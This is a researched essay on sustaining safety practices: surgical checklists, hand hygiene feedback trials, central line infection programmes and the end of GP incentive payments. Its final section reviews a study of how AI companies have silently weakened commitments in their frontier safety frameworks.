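A Dutch hospital found a stronger version of this result. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the odds of death there were 77% lower than before the checklist when teams completed it. The odds were 16% higher when teams completed part of it, which could be chance, and 57% higher when they completed none of it.

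That last figure reveals a problem, because an unused checklist shouldn't make surgery more dangerous than it was before the checklist existed. Teams probably skip the list when a patient is already in serious trouble and complete it when the operation is calm and routine. Urbach and colleagues also think this kind of selection explains much of the pattern. The English study adjusted for patients' risk, but some of the benefit it found may still have come from well-organised teams rather than the checklist. Full completion is probably better than partial completion, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

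#### Ontario after mandatory adoption

Urbach and colleagues avoided that selection problem by comparing all patients before and after hospitals adopted the checklist, whether or not the team completed it. From July 2010, Ontario required hospitals to publish their checklist compliance. The study covered more than 200,000 procedures at 101 hospitals, in one three-month period before each hospital adopted the checklist and one after. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

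The hospitals reported 92% compliance with the checklist across the province in the spring of 2010, and at least 98% after that June. A checklist coordinator, often an operating room nurse, typically decided whether each team had completed the list.

One reading is that the hospitals mostly just did the paperwork. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health took this view in an editorial published with the study, and the title of an article in The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, summarizes his view of the official figures. Ontario required no formal team training, and 37 of the 101 hospitals started using the checklist in April 2010, shortly before public reporting began.

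The checklist may instead do less than the pilot suggested. Urbach and colleagues point out that the pilot had no control group, that its staff knew about the study, and that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish them. The subtitle of their later summary, "Overpromised or Underdelivered?", leaves both explanations open (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*). They did test one version of the explanation that half-hearted use was to blame. If it was, hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and presumably with more enthusiasm, should have done better, but they didn't. However, the date of adoption is only a rough sign of enthusiasm.

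The Ontario result is also compatible with a modest benefit, though not with anything like the near-halving of deaths in the pilot. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. About 60% of the procedures were day cases and a fifth were eye operations, so many patients had little risk to begin with. Death rates fell by about 8% among inpatients and 9% among emergency patients, though these falls could also be due to chance. My best guess is that there was a small real effect, and that poor use made it smaller.

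Better compliance data could have helped settle the dispute by showing whether patients did better at hospitals that used the checklist properly. But nearly every hospital reported 98% to 100% compliance, so no one could tell from the official figures which hospitals those were.

### Recorded, observed and useful

A step may be recorded even though an independent observer did not see it happen, and a step that was observed can still fail to serve its purpose. The Auckland hospitals show the second problem. The pilot hospital carried out Sign In and Time Out far more often than its neighbour, but more of the people in the room paid attention when the neighbour did them. A nurse led every stage at the pilot hospital. At the neighbour, an anaesthetist led Sign In and a surgeon led Time Out, so the people whose attention mattered most had to take part. The students never saw everyone present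 stop to listen during any stage at either hospital.

Staff can also achieve a step's purpose without formally completing the step. In 24% of operations at the neighbouring hospital, they discussed blood clot prevention at some other point. Hannam and colleagues rightly didn't count this as compliance, but some of those patients probably still got the protection.

Judging whether a checklist served its purpose takes a different kind of audit. *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist* (2013) observed 294 British operations to assess whether the team shared all the information at Time Out, whether everyone was present, and whether people took an active part. In *Improving the quality of administration of the Surgical Safety Checklist* (2018), operating room staff in New Zealand could reliably tell good use of the checklist from bad, but they scored themselves more generously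 than outside observers did. Self-assessment can therefore help a team improve, but it's a poor way for a hospital, or an AI company reporting on its own safety tests, to assure outsiders.

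## What has kept compliance up in hospitals?

Hospitals have kept compliance up by continuing to measure it, telling staff the results and agreeing with them what to change. Randomised trials support the view that this works while it continues. There is much less evidence about whether improvements last after a programme ends. The largest body of that evidence comes from British general practice and shows large declines.

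### Feedback and goals on sixty wards

The strongest study, *The Feedback Intervention Trial (FIT)* (Fuller, Michie and colleagues, 2012), followed 60 wards in 16 English and Welsh hospitals for three years. Sixteen wards were intensive care units, and the other 44 mostly cared for elderly patients. All 60 already took part in a national hand hygiene campaign, with handrub at the bedside, posters and an audit at least every six months. The trial therefore tested what frequent, personal feedback adds to an ordinary campaign.

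It used a stepped wedge design. Every hospital began without the intervention, and the researchers drew lots by computer to set the order in which hospitals started it, in five groups between July 2007 and April 2008. As in the study of electronic badges, the researchers could compare wards that had started with wards still waiting, but here the order was random. Comparing wards in this way is useful when compliance is falling everywhere. A ward that holds steady while the others decline is benefiting from something, but a simple before-and-after study would find no effect.

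A nurse on each ward acted as coordinator and ran a four-week cycle, which took about 20 minutes a week:

- In week 1, the coordinator watched one nurse or healthcare assistant, gave feedback immediately and helped that person plan how to correct any lapse. One such plan was to use handrub even after touching only the patient's equipment.
- In week 2, the coordinator did the same with a doctor or another professional.
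- In week 3, the coordinator watched everyone in one area of the ward without commenting.
- In week 4, the coordinator presented the group's results at a ward meeting, where staff agreed on a plan.

Anyone with perfect compliance received a certificate for their annual appraisal. If someone lapsed twice or more, the coordinator watched them again within a month. The trial judged success by the figures of separate observers, not those of the coordinators. These observers visited secretly every six weeks, without knowing which wards had started the intervention.

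Only 33 of the 60 wards carried out the cycle. On those wards, compliance was 13 to 18 percentage points higher in intensive care, and 10 to 13 points higher in elderly care, than it would otherwise have been. The difference stayed roughly constant over an average of 12 months of use. The feedback mostly prevented a decline. Compliance in the intensive care units ended at 61%, where it had started, but Fuller and colleagues estimate that it would have fallen to 43% without the feedback. On the elderly care wards it fell from 58% to 52%, and they estimate that it would otherwise have fallen to 39%.

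The gains were much smaller across all 60 wards, including the 27 that never started the programme. Compliance rose by 7 to 9 points in intensive care and by 1 point in elderly care, a rise that could be due to chance. A hospital manager considering the programme should probably expect gains closer to these, because some wards will not carry it out.

Another reason to be careful with the higher figures is that the 33 wards had already improved after their hospitals' start dates but before they began the cycle. In intensive care, before the first feedback session, the odds of compliance were already 1.7 times their earlier level, and afterwards they were 2.1 times that level. On a logarithmic scale, roughly two-thirds of the improvement on both types of ward came before the cycle began. Staff may have made an effort because they knew the cycle was coming, or the wards may have been about to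 improve anyway.

Some evidence does suggest that the feedback itself helped. Coordinators filled in a form for each session, and intensive care units had higher compliance in months when the units returned more forms. Their odds of compliance were 1.8 times the original level in months with no forms and 2.7 times in months with four or more. Elderly care wards showed no such pattern.

Even the wards that took part returned only a third of the expected forms. They started five months late on average, and 11 of the 60 wards never sent anyone to the training. Nobody retrained the coordinators or checked their work, which Fuller and colleagues think may have weakened the effect. Staff in an earlier pilot had suggested making the cycle part of the hospital's normal audits, with more than one coordinator per ward and time set aside for the work.

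### Adding goals, rewards and accountability

Many hospitals start from the World Health Organization's package for hand hygiene, which has five parts: handrub and sinks within reach, training, observation with feedback, reminders, and visible support from the institution. Luangasanatip, Hongsuwan and colleagues (2015), in *Comparative efficacy of interventions to promote hand hygiene in hospital*, examined whether anything improves on the package. They screened 3,639 studies and kept the 41 that met minimum standards of design.

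Two randomised trials, the Feedback Intervention Trial and one covering 67 wards in three Dutch hospitals, added goal setting to the package. In the Dutch trial, compliance rose from 23% to 42% with the standard approach and from 20% to 53% with goal setting added. The wards that set goals also had coaching and role models, so goal setting may not explain all of the extra improvement. In the two trials combined, the odds of compliance were 35% higher with the additions (95% confidence interval 4% to 76%).

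For the non-randomised studies, Luangasanatip and colleagues used a network meta-analysis, which can compare two programmes that no study has tested against each other. If one study compares programme A with doing nothing and another compares programme B with doing nothing, the two results give an indirect estimate of A against B. The estimated odds of compliance were 1.8 times as high with the WHO package plus goals, rewards or accountability as with the package alone, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 12.2, so the additions could have greatly reduced compliance or greatly increased it. The analysis also grouped the three additions together, so it can't separate their effects.

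Only one of the re-analysed time series tested accountability as a separate step. Staff in that programme already had the WHO package, rewards and goals. After managers added measures to hold individuals and units accountable, compliance averaged 15 points higher than the earlier trend predicted. The result is promising, but it comes from a single programme with no control group.

#### Falling before the programme began

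In 12 of the 22 comparisons that Luangasanatip and colleagues re-analysed, compliance was declining before the new programme started. In seven of those cases the hospital reported no promotion of hand hygiene, and in four it relied on education or reminders alone. In the remaining case, the programme that later added accountability, compliance was slipping slightly from about 81% even with the full package, rewards and goals in place.

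The evidence for a decline is weaker than the count of 12 suggests. In five of the cases the downward slope was smaller than its standard error, so compliance may have been flat. Hospitals may also be more likely to launch a programme when they notice that compliance is falling. Even so, the pattern fits the decline that Fuller and colleagues estimated for wards without feedback, and suggests that posters and lectures alone often don't hold compliance steady.

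Only one comparison showed compliance trending downward after the new programme began, and neither of the two studies that ran for at least two years found a decline. Most studies were too short to test properly for a decline, since only 11 of the 32 time series in the review lasted more than a year. Hospitals seem to gain little by relaunching what they already do. In both of the clearly described comparisons with no improvement, the hospital had every part of the package in place before the new programme began.

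### The Michigan Keystone programme

The best-known success in keeping up a safety practice is the Keystone programme, which set out to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines in intensive care units across Michigan. Central lines are tubes that doctors insert into a large vein near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along the line and cause a dangerous infection.

The checklist that people often credit for its success was one part of a much larger programme. The checklist had five practices. Staff should clean their hands, disinfect the patient's skin with chlorhexidine, use full sterile coverings, preferably choose the vein under the collarbone, and remove lines the patient no longer needs. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* (Aveling, Martin and colleagues, 2017) reports that every hospital also had to send a letter of commitment naming a team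 that included a senior manager, an infection control specialist, a doctor and a nurse. The teams joined regular conference calls and met at statewide workshops twice a year. They sent in their infection data every month and got their own rates back.

*Human Factors Engineering Contributions to Infection Prevention and Control* (Drews, Visnovsky and Mayer, 2019) describes further parts of the programme. Hospitals put everything needed for inserting a line on one cart, so that nobody had to skip a step because an item was missing. Staff were allowed to stop a colleague who broke the rules, and they discussed every day whether each patient still needed the line. The paper also cites a Spanish programme that at first relied on checklists alone. Infections fell there only after hospitals adopted the full programme.

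In the 103 Michigan units that took part, the median infection rate fell from 2.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to zero and stayed there over 15 months of follow-up. The units were still reporting their infections during that time, so the result shows that the programme kept working, but not whether the gains would have lasted after it ended.

The original study had no control group. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that later research suggests the programme probably did help. A randomised trial in other hospitals found that infections fell faster with the programme than under the existing trend. A comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals with 364 others found that deaths in hospital fell more at the Keystone hospitals, but found no significant difference in deaths within 30 days.

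#### Why England got a different result

Between 2009 and 2011, more than 200 English intensive care units took part in Matching Michigan, which aimed to repeat the success. Infections fell by about 60%, to 1.48 per 1,000 days, almost exactly the average Michigan had reached. But the units joined in four stages, and those still waiting to join improved as fast as those already taking part. Infections that patients caught outside intensive care, which the programme did not target, also fell at the same rate. The programme may have added little to an improvement already under way.

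Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 units, 17 of which took part in the programme. One unit transformed its practice, and its staff credited the programme. Five used it to boost work they were already doing, and 11 changed little. The English version kept most of Keystone's components but lost much of the contact between hospitals. Each group attended two training events and never met again, and the organisers dropped the teleconferences because few people joined.

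English staff also had less reason to think they needed the programme. The recommended practices had been government policy since 2007, and the first group of units started with an average of 3.7 infections per 1,000 days, compared with 7.7 in Michigan. In one unit, somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". A government agency ran the programme, and many doctors saw it as another order from above.

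Some units had adopted the checklist without understanding how to use it. Only eight of the 17 units knew to go through it while inserting the line, rather than fill it in afterwards as an audit form, and only two consistently did so. Only three units displayed their infection rates where staff could see them. A senior nurse at one hospital said that after executives kept emailing about missing data, staff went "back to just tick boxing".

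The unit that changed most had discovered that its infection rate was much higher than its staff had thought. A senior doctor then formed a team of nurses and doctors, which asked senior nurses to watch every insertion and interrupt if they saw a mistake. The senior doctors had nurses watch them too, so that junior staff could see that the rules applied to everyone. Some other units dismissed a high rate as bad data. Others took a low rate as proof that they had nothing to change, even when they hadn't counted infections carefully enough to know.

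Dixon-Woods and colleagues accept that the comparison with the waiting units may understate the programme's effect, because those units knew about it and faced the same national pressure. Their explanation of Keystone's success is also partly guesswork, because nobody made similar observations in Michigan at the time.

England tried to make the measuring permanent. *Matching Michigan* had exposed large differences in how units detected and reported infections, so in 2011 a group from several professions set out to build a standard national system, according to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*. The system's first results start only in April 2017.

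#### Longer national programmes

Israel has one of the longer records. *Impact of intensified prevention measures on rates of hospital-acquired bloodstream infection* reports that central line infections in intensive care fell from 7.4 per 1,000 line-days to 3.8 and then 2.1 over three phases of a programme between 2011 and 2019. The fall from 3.8 to 2.1 could be chance, and without a control group some of the improvement may reflect a general trend, as in England. But infections can stay down for years while a national effort continues, as they did in Israel.

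Long programmes also lose participants. In *A National Collaborative Project to Decrease Healthcare-Associated Infections in Intensive Care Units* (2026), Portuguese teams that completed all 36 months cut central line infections by 66%, but at most half of the teams stayed that long. Teams that dropped out may have done worse, so 66% is a poor estimate of the project's overall effect.

### Giving staff the job of checking

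*Sustaining compliance with hand hygiene when resources are low* (Abou Mrad, Saliba and colleagues, 2020) describes a university hospital in Beirut where doctors and trainees on the children's wards checked each other's hand hygiene. The researchers added this "ownership" and a 90% compliance goal to the WHO's hand hygiene package. Each week, the department randomly picked one member of a unit's medical team to make 20 anonymous observations of colleagues. Anyone who failed to clean their hands got an email explaining the lapse. Anyone with three lapses had to meet the director of quality, and nobody had a fourth.

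Compliance averaged 94% over about 20 months. It stayed at that average in the second year, even though the department cut observations from 294 a month to 57. Only three of the 95 people asked to observe their colleagues refused, and the work fitted into their normal duties at no extra cost.

The improvement was small, however. In an audit before the programme, doctors cleaned their hands on about 90% of occasions. The paper also gives lower baselines of 86% before touching a patient and 80% afterwards. There was no control group, and staff could have behaved better because they knew a colleague might be watching, or colleagues could have scored them generously.

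Abou Mrad and colleagues argue that this observer effect was minimal, because rotavirus infections on the wards coincided with drops in compliance. The timing matches only loosely, since the infections came in January, May and August 2017, while compliance after touching a patient fell below 90% only in November and December 2016 and August 2017. There were also four infections in 2017, compared with three in 2015, before the programme began.

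### Better equipment, and infections that returned

Equipment can make the correct procedure easier to follow. Drews and colleagues describe a kit for looking after central lines, with supplies in pockets arranged in the order staff need them. It includes hand gel, so staff don't have to walk to a dispenser, and an empty pocket shows that a step is done. Over a 29-month before-and-after study, staff followed the procedure more closely and infections fell. With a kit like this, staff don't have to remember the steps from a lecture, but the hospital has to keep buying the kits.

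An intensive care unit in Osaka relied mainly on training to prevent infections, which fell at first but later returned. *An educational program for decreasing catheter-related bloodstream infections in intensive care units* (Shimoyama, Umegaki and colleagues, 2017) reports that newly hired doctors had to watch a video and attend lectures, and most also had practical sessions and a test. The unit had four central line infections in 2009, the year before the programme, none in 2011, and one in each of the next three years.

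The numbers are too small to show whether the training was losing its effect, though Shimoyama and colleagues conclude that the benefit may not last. The rise from zero infections to one a year could easily be chance, and the rate from 2012 to 2014 was still about 80% below the original. The lectures also continued, with an update in 2013, so any loss of effect would have happened while the programme was still running.

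### What happened when the payments stopped

The clearest evidence on what happens when a programme ends comes from family doctors in Britain. In April 2004, the National Health Service began paying general practices for meeting quality targets, such as checking the feet of patients with diabetes. The scheme, called the Quality and Outcomes Framework, at first provided 20% to 25% of a practice's income. Scotland abolished it in 2016 while England kept it, so researchers could use England as a comparison.

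Recorded quality of care fell in Scotland after financial incentives for primary care were withdrawn. Morales, Minchin and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives*, found significant falls relative to England in 12 of 16 indicators after one year and 10 of 16 after three. The largest fall was in mental health care plans, at 40 percentage points after three years. Diabetic foot checks fell by 23 points and control of high blood pressure by 14, but flu vaccination showed no significant difference.

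Some of this decline may be in record-keeping rather than care. Mental health plans and foot checks counted only if the practice ticked a box, and one aim of the abolition was to free doctors from such tasks. Even the blood pressure figures depend partly on record-keeping, because a patient without a recent reading counted the same as one with high blood pressure. We therefore can't tell from the records how much worse patients' care became.

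*Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 studies of the scheme. The typical indicator was 6.1 points above its previous trend one year after payments began, but only 0.7 points above it after three years. When payments stopped, the typical indicator was 10.7 points below trend after one year and 12.8 points below after three. These figures exaggerate the contrast between the gain and the loss because they cover different indicators. In the sets of indicators with data on both the start and the end of payments, the median gain after three years of payment was 1.4 points, and the median loss three years after withdrawal was 3.9 points.

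Quality may therefore fall further when a payment ends than it rose when the payment began. Handwashing reportedly fell below its earlier level on wards that removed electronic badges. The explanations suggested for that drop, crowding out and a signal to staff that management no longer cares, could also apply to payments.

Performance does not always drop when payments end. Morales and colleagues describe an earlier study that found no decline in eight indicators after payments stopped. For seven of them, practices still had a related incentive. For example, they were no longer paid for measuring heart patients' blood pressure, but they were still paid for controlling it, which they could not show without measuring it. In Tower Hamlets, in east London, 29 of 36 practices swapped the national scheme for a local one without losing money. Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford (2024), in *Opting out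 of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)*, found only a small, though statistically significant, drop in their performance on the national targets.

### What lasts after a programme ends

Most of the hospital studies measured compliance while the programme was running. The table separates those results from the few measurements taken afterwards; a dash means the study has none.

| Programme | While it ran | After it ended |
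|---|---|---|
| Feedback and goals, intensive care (Fuller and colleagues) | Compliance held at 61%, against an estimated fall to 43% | – |
| Dutch goal-setting trial (Luangasanatip and colleagues) | Compliance rose from 20% to 53% | Improvement still present six months later |
| Keystone (Aveling and colleagues) | Median infection rate fell from 2.7 to 0 and stayed there for 15 months | – |
| Staff surveillance in Beirut (Abou Mrad and colleagues) | Compliance averaged 94% for about 20 months | – |
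| Payments to general practices (Ho and colleagues) | 6.1 points above trend after one year, 0.7 after three | 10.7 points below trend after one year, 12.8 after three |

The Dutch trial is encouraging, but six months is a short time. The improvement also lasted in the group without the extra goal setting, so the trial doesn't show that goal setting makes improvements last longer.

Hospitals can keep part of an improvement after a programme ends. In *Implementation of 2% Chlorhexidine Bathing to Reduce Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025), an intensive care unit began washing patients with a disinfectant. Infections fell from 3.43 per 1,000 to 0.58 during the programme and rose to 1.59 afterwards, so about 65% of the reduction remained.

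Hospitals can also keep up hand hygiene activities without anyone knowing whether staff still comply. Allegranzi, Bagheri Nejad and Pittet (2011), in *Indicators of long-term sustainability of hand hygiene improvement and barriers*, interviewed coordinators at the eight sites that had piloted the WHO package. Two years later, seven sites still measured compliance at least once a year, but the interviews did not establish how high it was. The coordinators described threats to the work, including staff turnover, loss of support from leaders, and the end of regular budgets for handrub.

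#### Few trials of sustainment itself

Researchers have documented the decline of new practices much better than they have tested remedies. *Advancing understanding and identifying strategies for sustaining evidence-based practices* (Birken, Haines and colleagues, 2020) examines nine reviews covering 648 studies and describes the decline as "well-documented yet poorly understood". The studies used 76 theories and frameworks, most of them only once, which makes it hard to combine their findings. *Evidence-based intervention sustainability strategies* (Hailemariam, Bustos and colleagues, 2019) covers 26 studies, including the six Nathan and colleagues mention of deliberate attempts to sustain a practice.

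Randomised evidence is even scarcer. In *A systematic review to determine the effect of strategies*, Riley-Gibson, Hall and colleagues (2025) searched for trials of ways to sustain programmes against chronic disease and found three, none in a hospital. Only two of the 25 strategies used, developing educational materials and distributing them, appeared in all three trials. It was impossible to tell from these trials which strategy had made a difference.

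The review counts two of the three trials as favourable based only on the direction of their results, not their size or statistical significance. One of the two was clearly positive: 46% of the American after-school centres that received planning tools, training and technical help were still running a programme to prevent drug and alcohol use after two years, compared with none of the centres without that support. The other trial covered 188 Australian sports clubs that had adopted rules for serving alcohol responsibly. Clubs with an online support programme kept an average of only 0.1 more of the 13 recommended practices than the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had largely kept up the practices.

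In the third trial, which covered 34 American community health centres, some centres received extra training, staff champions and videos for patients, on top of an existing programme of diabetes care. Two years later, their patients were less likely to have received advice on diet and exercise than patients at centres with ordinary support. Riley-Gibson and colleagues rate this trial at high risk of bias, so it is weak evidence that the extra support did harm. Hospitals still have a reason to test such support before they rely on it.

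## How have the written commitments changed?

When AI companies change an existing commitment in a safety framework, they usually weaken it. About three-quarters of the changes that Zhu traced in *Silent Revision* weaken a commitment, remove it or move it to another document. The companies have also added many new commitments. When they describe a revision, they often don't say which commitments they changed, or whether they strengthened or weakened them.

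Zhu's study is the first to systematically track individual commitments across versions of a framework. It covers only the text of the frameworks, not what the companies do.

### How Zhu traced a commitment

The study covers the twelve companies on METR's list. Zhu collected every public version of their frameworks that could still be found, and each company's own account of its changes. Seven companies have published more than one version, for a total of 19 revisions up to July 2026.

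The main analysis covers twelve of these revisions. Five of the other seven came with a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu treats a redlined revision as having no silent changes.

For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the older version and looked for a passage in the newer one that covered the same subject, even if the company had moved or reworded it. Zhu then classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. A commitment that became stricter in one way and looser in another counted as weakened. Zhu counted commitments that appeared only in the newer version as added.

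The results count only material changes, so they exclude rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong. Replacing "will" with "aim to" is material, and so is replacing "aim to" with "may". Dropping an item from a list is material if the list began with "including", because that word guarantees that the commitment covers every item named, but not if the list began with "for example".

Zhu then classified each change by how the company's changelog or announcement described it. A change is announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. For example, Microsoft went from promising a review of its framework every six months to promising one at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions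 "adjusting the update cadence", which doesn't show that reviews may become less frequent. A change is silent if the account doesn't mention it at all.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account fails to identify. It has a strict form, which treats partly announced changes as silent, and a lenient form, which doesn't:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

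lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### OpenAI's first revision

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025. Zhu found 42 material changes between the two versions, of which 30 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, two strengthened one, and ten were additions. OpenAI announced 18 of the changes, partly announced 14 and did not announce 10. The share of unannounced changes is 57% if the partly announced ones are included (the strict rate) and 24% if they are not (the lenient rate).

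One of the announced changes lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attaches four conditions. The company would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, conclude that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The conditions offer some protection, but OpenAI would judge whether it had met them.

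OpenAI made some changes without listing them in the new version's twelve-item changelog. The trial version committed OpenAI to "continue to enable external research and government access" when it released models, but the new version keeps only an optional clause on third-party evaluation. The new version also adds a footnote under which models that OpenAI makes by modifying one below its "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

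OpenAI explained that it removed persuasion from the framework because it now handles the risk through its Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. None of these commits the company to test a model's persuasive abilities before release, so they probably don't fully replace the earlier commitment. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of research topics, for which it is still developing threat models and tests.

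The trial version also set up a dedicated workstream to look for new kinds of risk, because OpenAI thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites the workstream as a safeguard that has since disappeared. But the revision also introduced Safeguards Reports, in which OpenAI sets out how it will design strong protections and check that they work.

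### Twelve revisions compared

The table gives Zhu's counts for all twelve revisions. xAI published no account of its changes, so it has no silent revision rate.

| Revision | Date of new version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
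| OpenAI trial version to 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first revision | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, first revision | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
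| xAI, between two drafts | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| xAI, draft to final | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| xAI, second version | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | – | – |
| xAI, third version | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

Excluding additions, 230 of 306 material changes (75%, 95% confidence interval 70% to 80%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. No single company is responsible for this result, since the share stays between 67% and 78% whichever company is left out. The exceptions are Meta's revision, Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, and a small revision by xAI in late 2025, each of which strengthened more commitments than it weakened.

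The 75% figure leaves out 173 added commitments. If we count every addition as an improvement, about 250 changes made the frameworks stricter and 230 made them looser. This probably makes the companies look better than they should, because an added commitment can be as weak as saying the company "may" do something. A third of the additions come from Meta's revision alone. The frameworks have grown longer while many of their older promises have weakened, and counting changes can't show whether the additions make up for that.

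#### What the companies disclosed

Eight of the revisions, containing 392 material changes, came with the company's account of what had changed. These accounts left out 30% of the changes entirely, which is the share that were silent on the lenient reading. They mentioned another 34% only in general terms, and the strict reading counts these as silent too, for a total of 64%.

These rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a company loosens three related commitments and announces them in one vague line, Zhu counts three partly announced changes. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

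xAI's lack of any changelog has the opposite effect, because it takes the company out of the calculation altogether. If we treat all 88 of xAI's material changes as silent, the overall strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The pattern held within seven of the eight revisions, though some of those comparisons include only two or four strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the rates were nearly equal, at 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. Companies seem to mention the area of a change about as often in either case, but they are less likely to say which way the commitment moved when they have weakened it.

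The revision from DeepMind's version 3.0 to 3.1 has the lowest strict rate in the study. DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten changes that strengthened its commitments and none of the six that weakened them.

Zhu doesn't conclude that companies hide weakenings on purpose. The people who write a changelog may simply be more eager to describe the new measures they worked on.

Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but, on the strict reading, left out 67% of the changes. Companies that listed more separate items in their explanations tended to leave out less, but eight revisions are too few to establish this.

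Zhu also tested the redline of Anthropic's changes from version 3.0 to 3.1. It marked all five material changes, but the prose accounts published with it did not fully announce two of them. Even the redline did not make clear whether those two changes made the commitments stricter or looser.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a justification for material changes. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before that date and 67% in the five after it. There is no sign that the law reduced silent revision, but there are too few cases to show much about its effect.

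#### Language models did most of the coding

A version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first coded all 710 commitments in the study. Zhu checked 244 of its decisions individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 led to only one change. Claude then repeated the coding three times, and Zhu re-examined 249 commitments where at least one of these runs differed from the earlier decision.

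Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and settled the disputes. Nobody else coded the commitments independently. All the models involved came from Anthropic, one of the companies under study.

The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgements. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, because many changes were reclassified from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

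The strict rate has its own weakness. Zhu gave two other Claude models a sample of 50 commitments, and they agreed almost perfectly on which changes were material. They agreed less on whether the company had announced those changes, scoring only about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is below the 0.667 usually expected even for tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

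The finding that most changes to existing commitments weaken them seems more reliable. In the same sample, the share was 77% and 78% under the two models' coding, compared with 85% under Zhu's. Independent human coders could still disagree, and Zhu has published the material they would need. The study has no figures for other industries, so it is unclear whether a strict rate of 64% is unusually high.

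### Numbers and firm promises that disappeared

The counts treat every material change as equal, so they can't show which ones matter. Among the most important are changes to capability thresholds.

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model reached that threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0, published that September, refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

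Without a number or a reference period, outsiders can't easily tell when a model has crossed the threshold, though DeepMind's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened". The new text also replaces "can or has been used" with "has been used". Read literally, the new wording means that a model that could double the pace of research no longer reaches the threshold until somebody has used it that way.

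Other parts of the same revision gave DeepMind more discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds that DeepMind changed its statement that it "will" update a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, to say that it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary. The revision also replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know who is responsible.

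But version 3.0 also covered more kinds of danger. According to the paper, DeepMind is the only company whose framework includes all four areas examined: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

xAI made similar changes between its draft of February 2025 and its final framework that August. The draft committed the company to have outside experts test its safeguards, and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications, and it "may notify" law enforcement.

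The final version also dropped specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability. A company can reasonably change a draft, so this revision is weaker evidence of erosion than a change to a policy in force would be.

Until June 2026, xAI's written commitments allowed it to deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. This was a lax standard, but anyone with access to the model could check it. The revised version refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and gives no figure.

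A company can strengthen more commitments than it weakens and still weaken an important one. In its April 2026 revision, Meta strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57. One of the 11 concerned models that reach its "high" risk threshold, for which Meta changed the instruction from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Meta must now show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and provide strong additional evidence that they can withstand attack. The old version also called for mitigations to reduce the risk, so the practical difference may be smaller than the new label suggests. Meta announced the change in its changelog.

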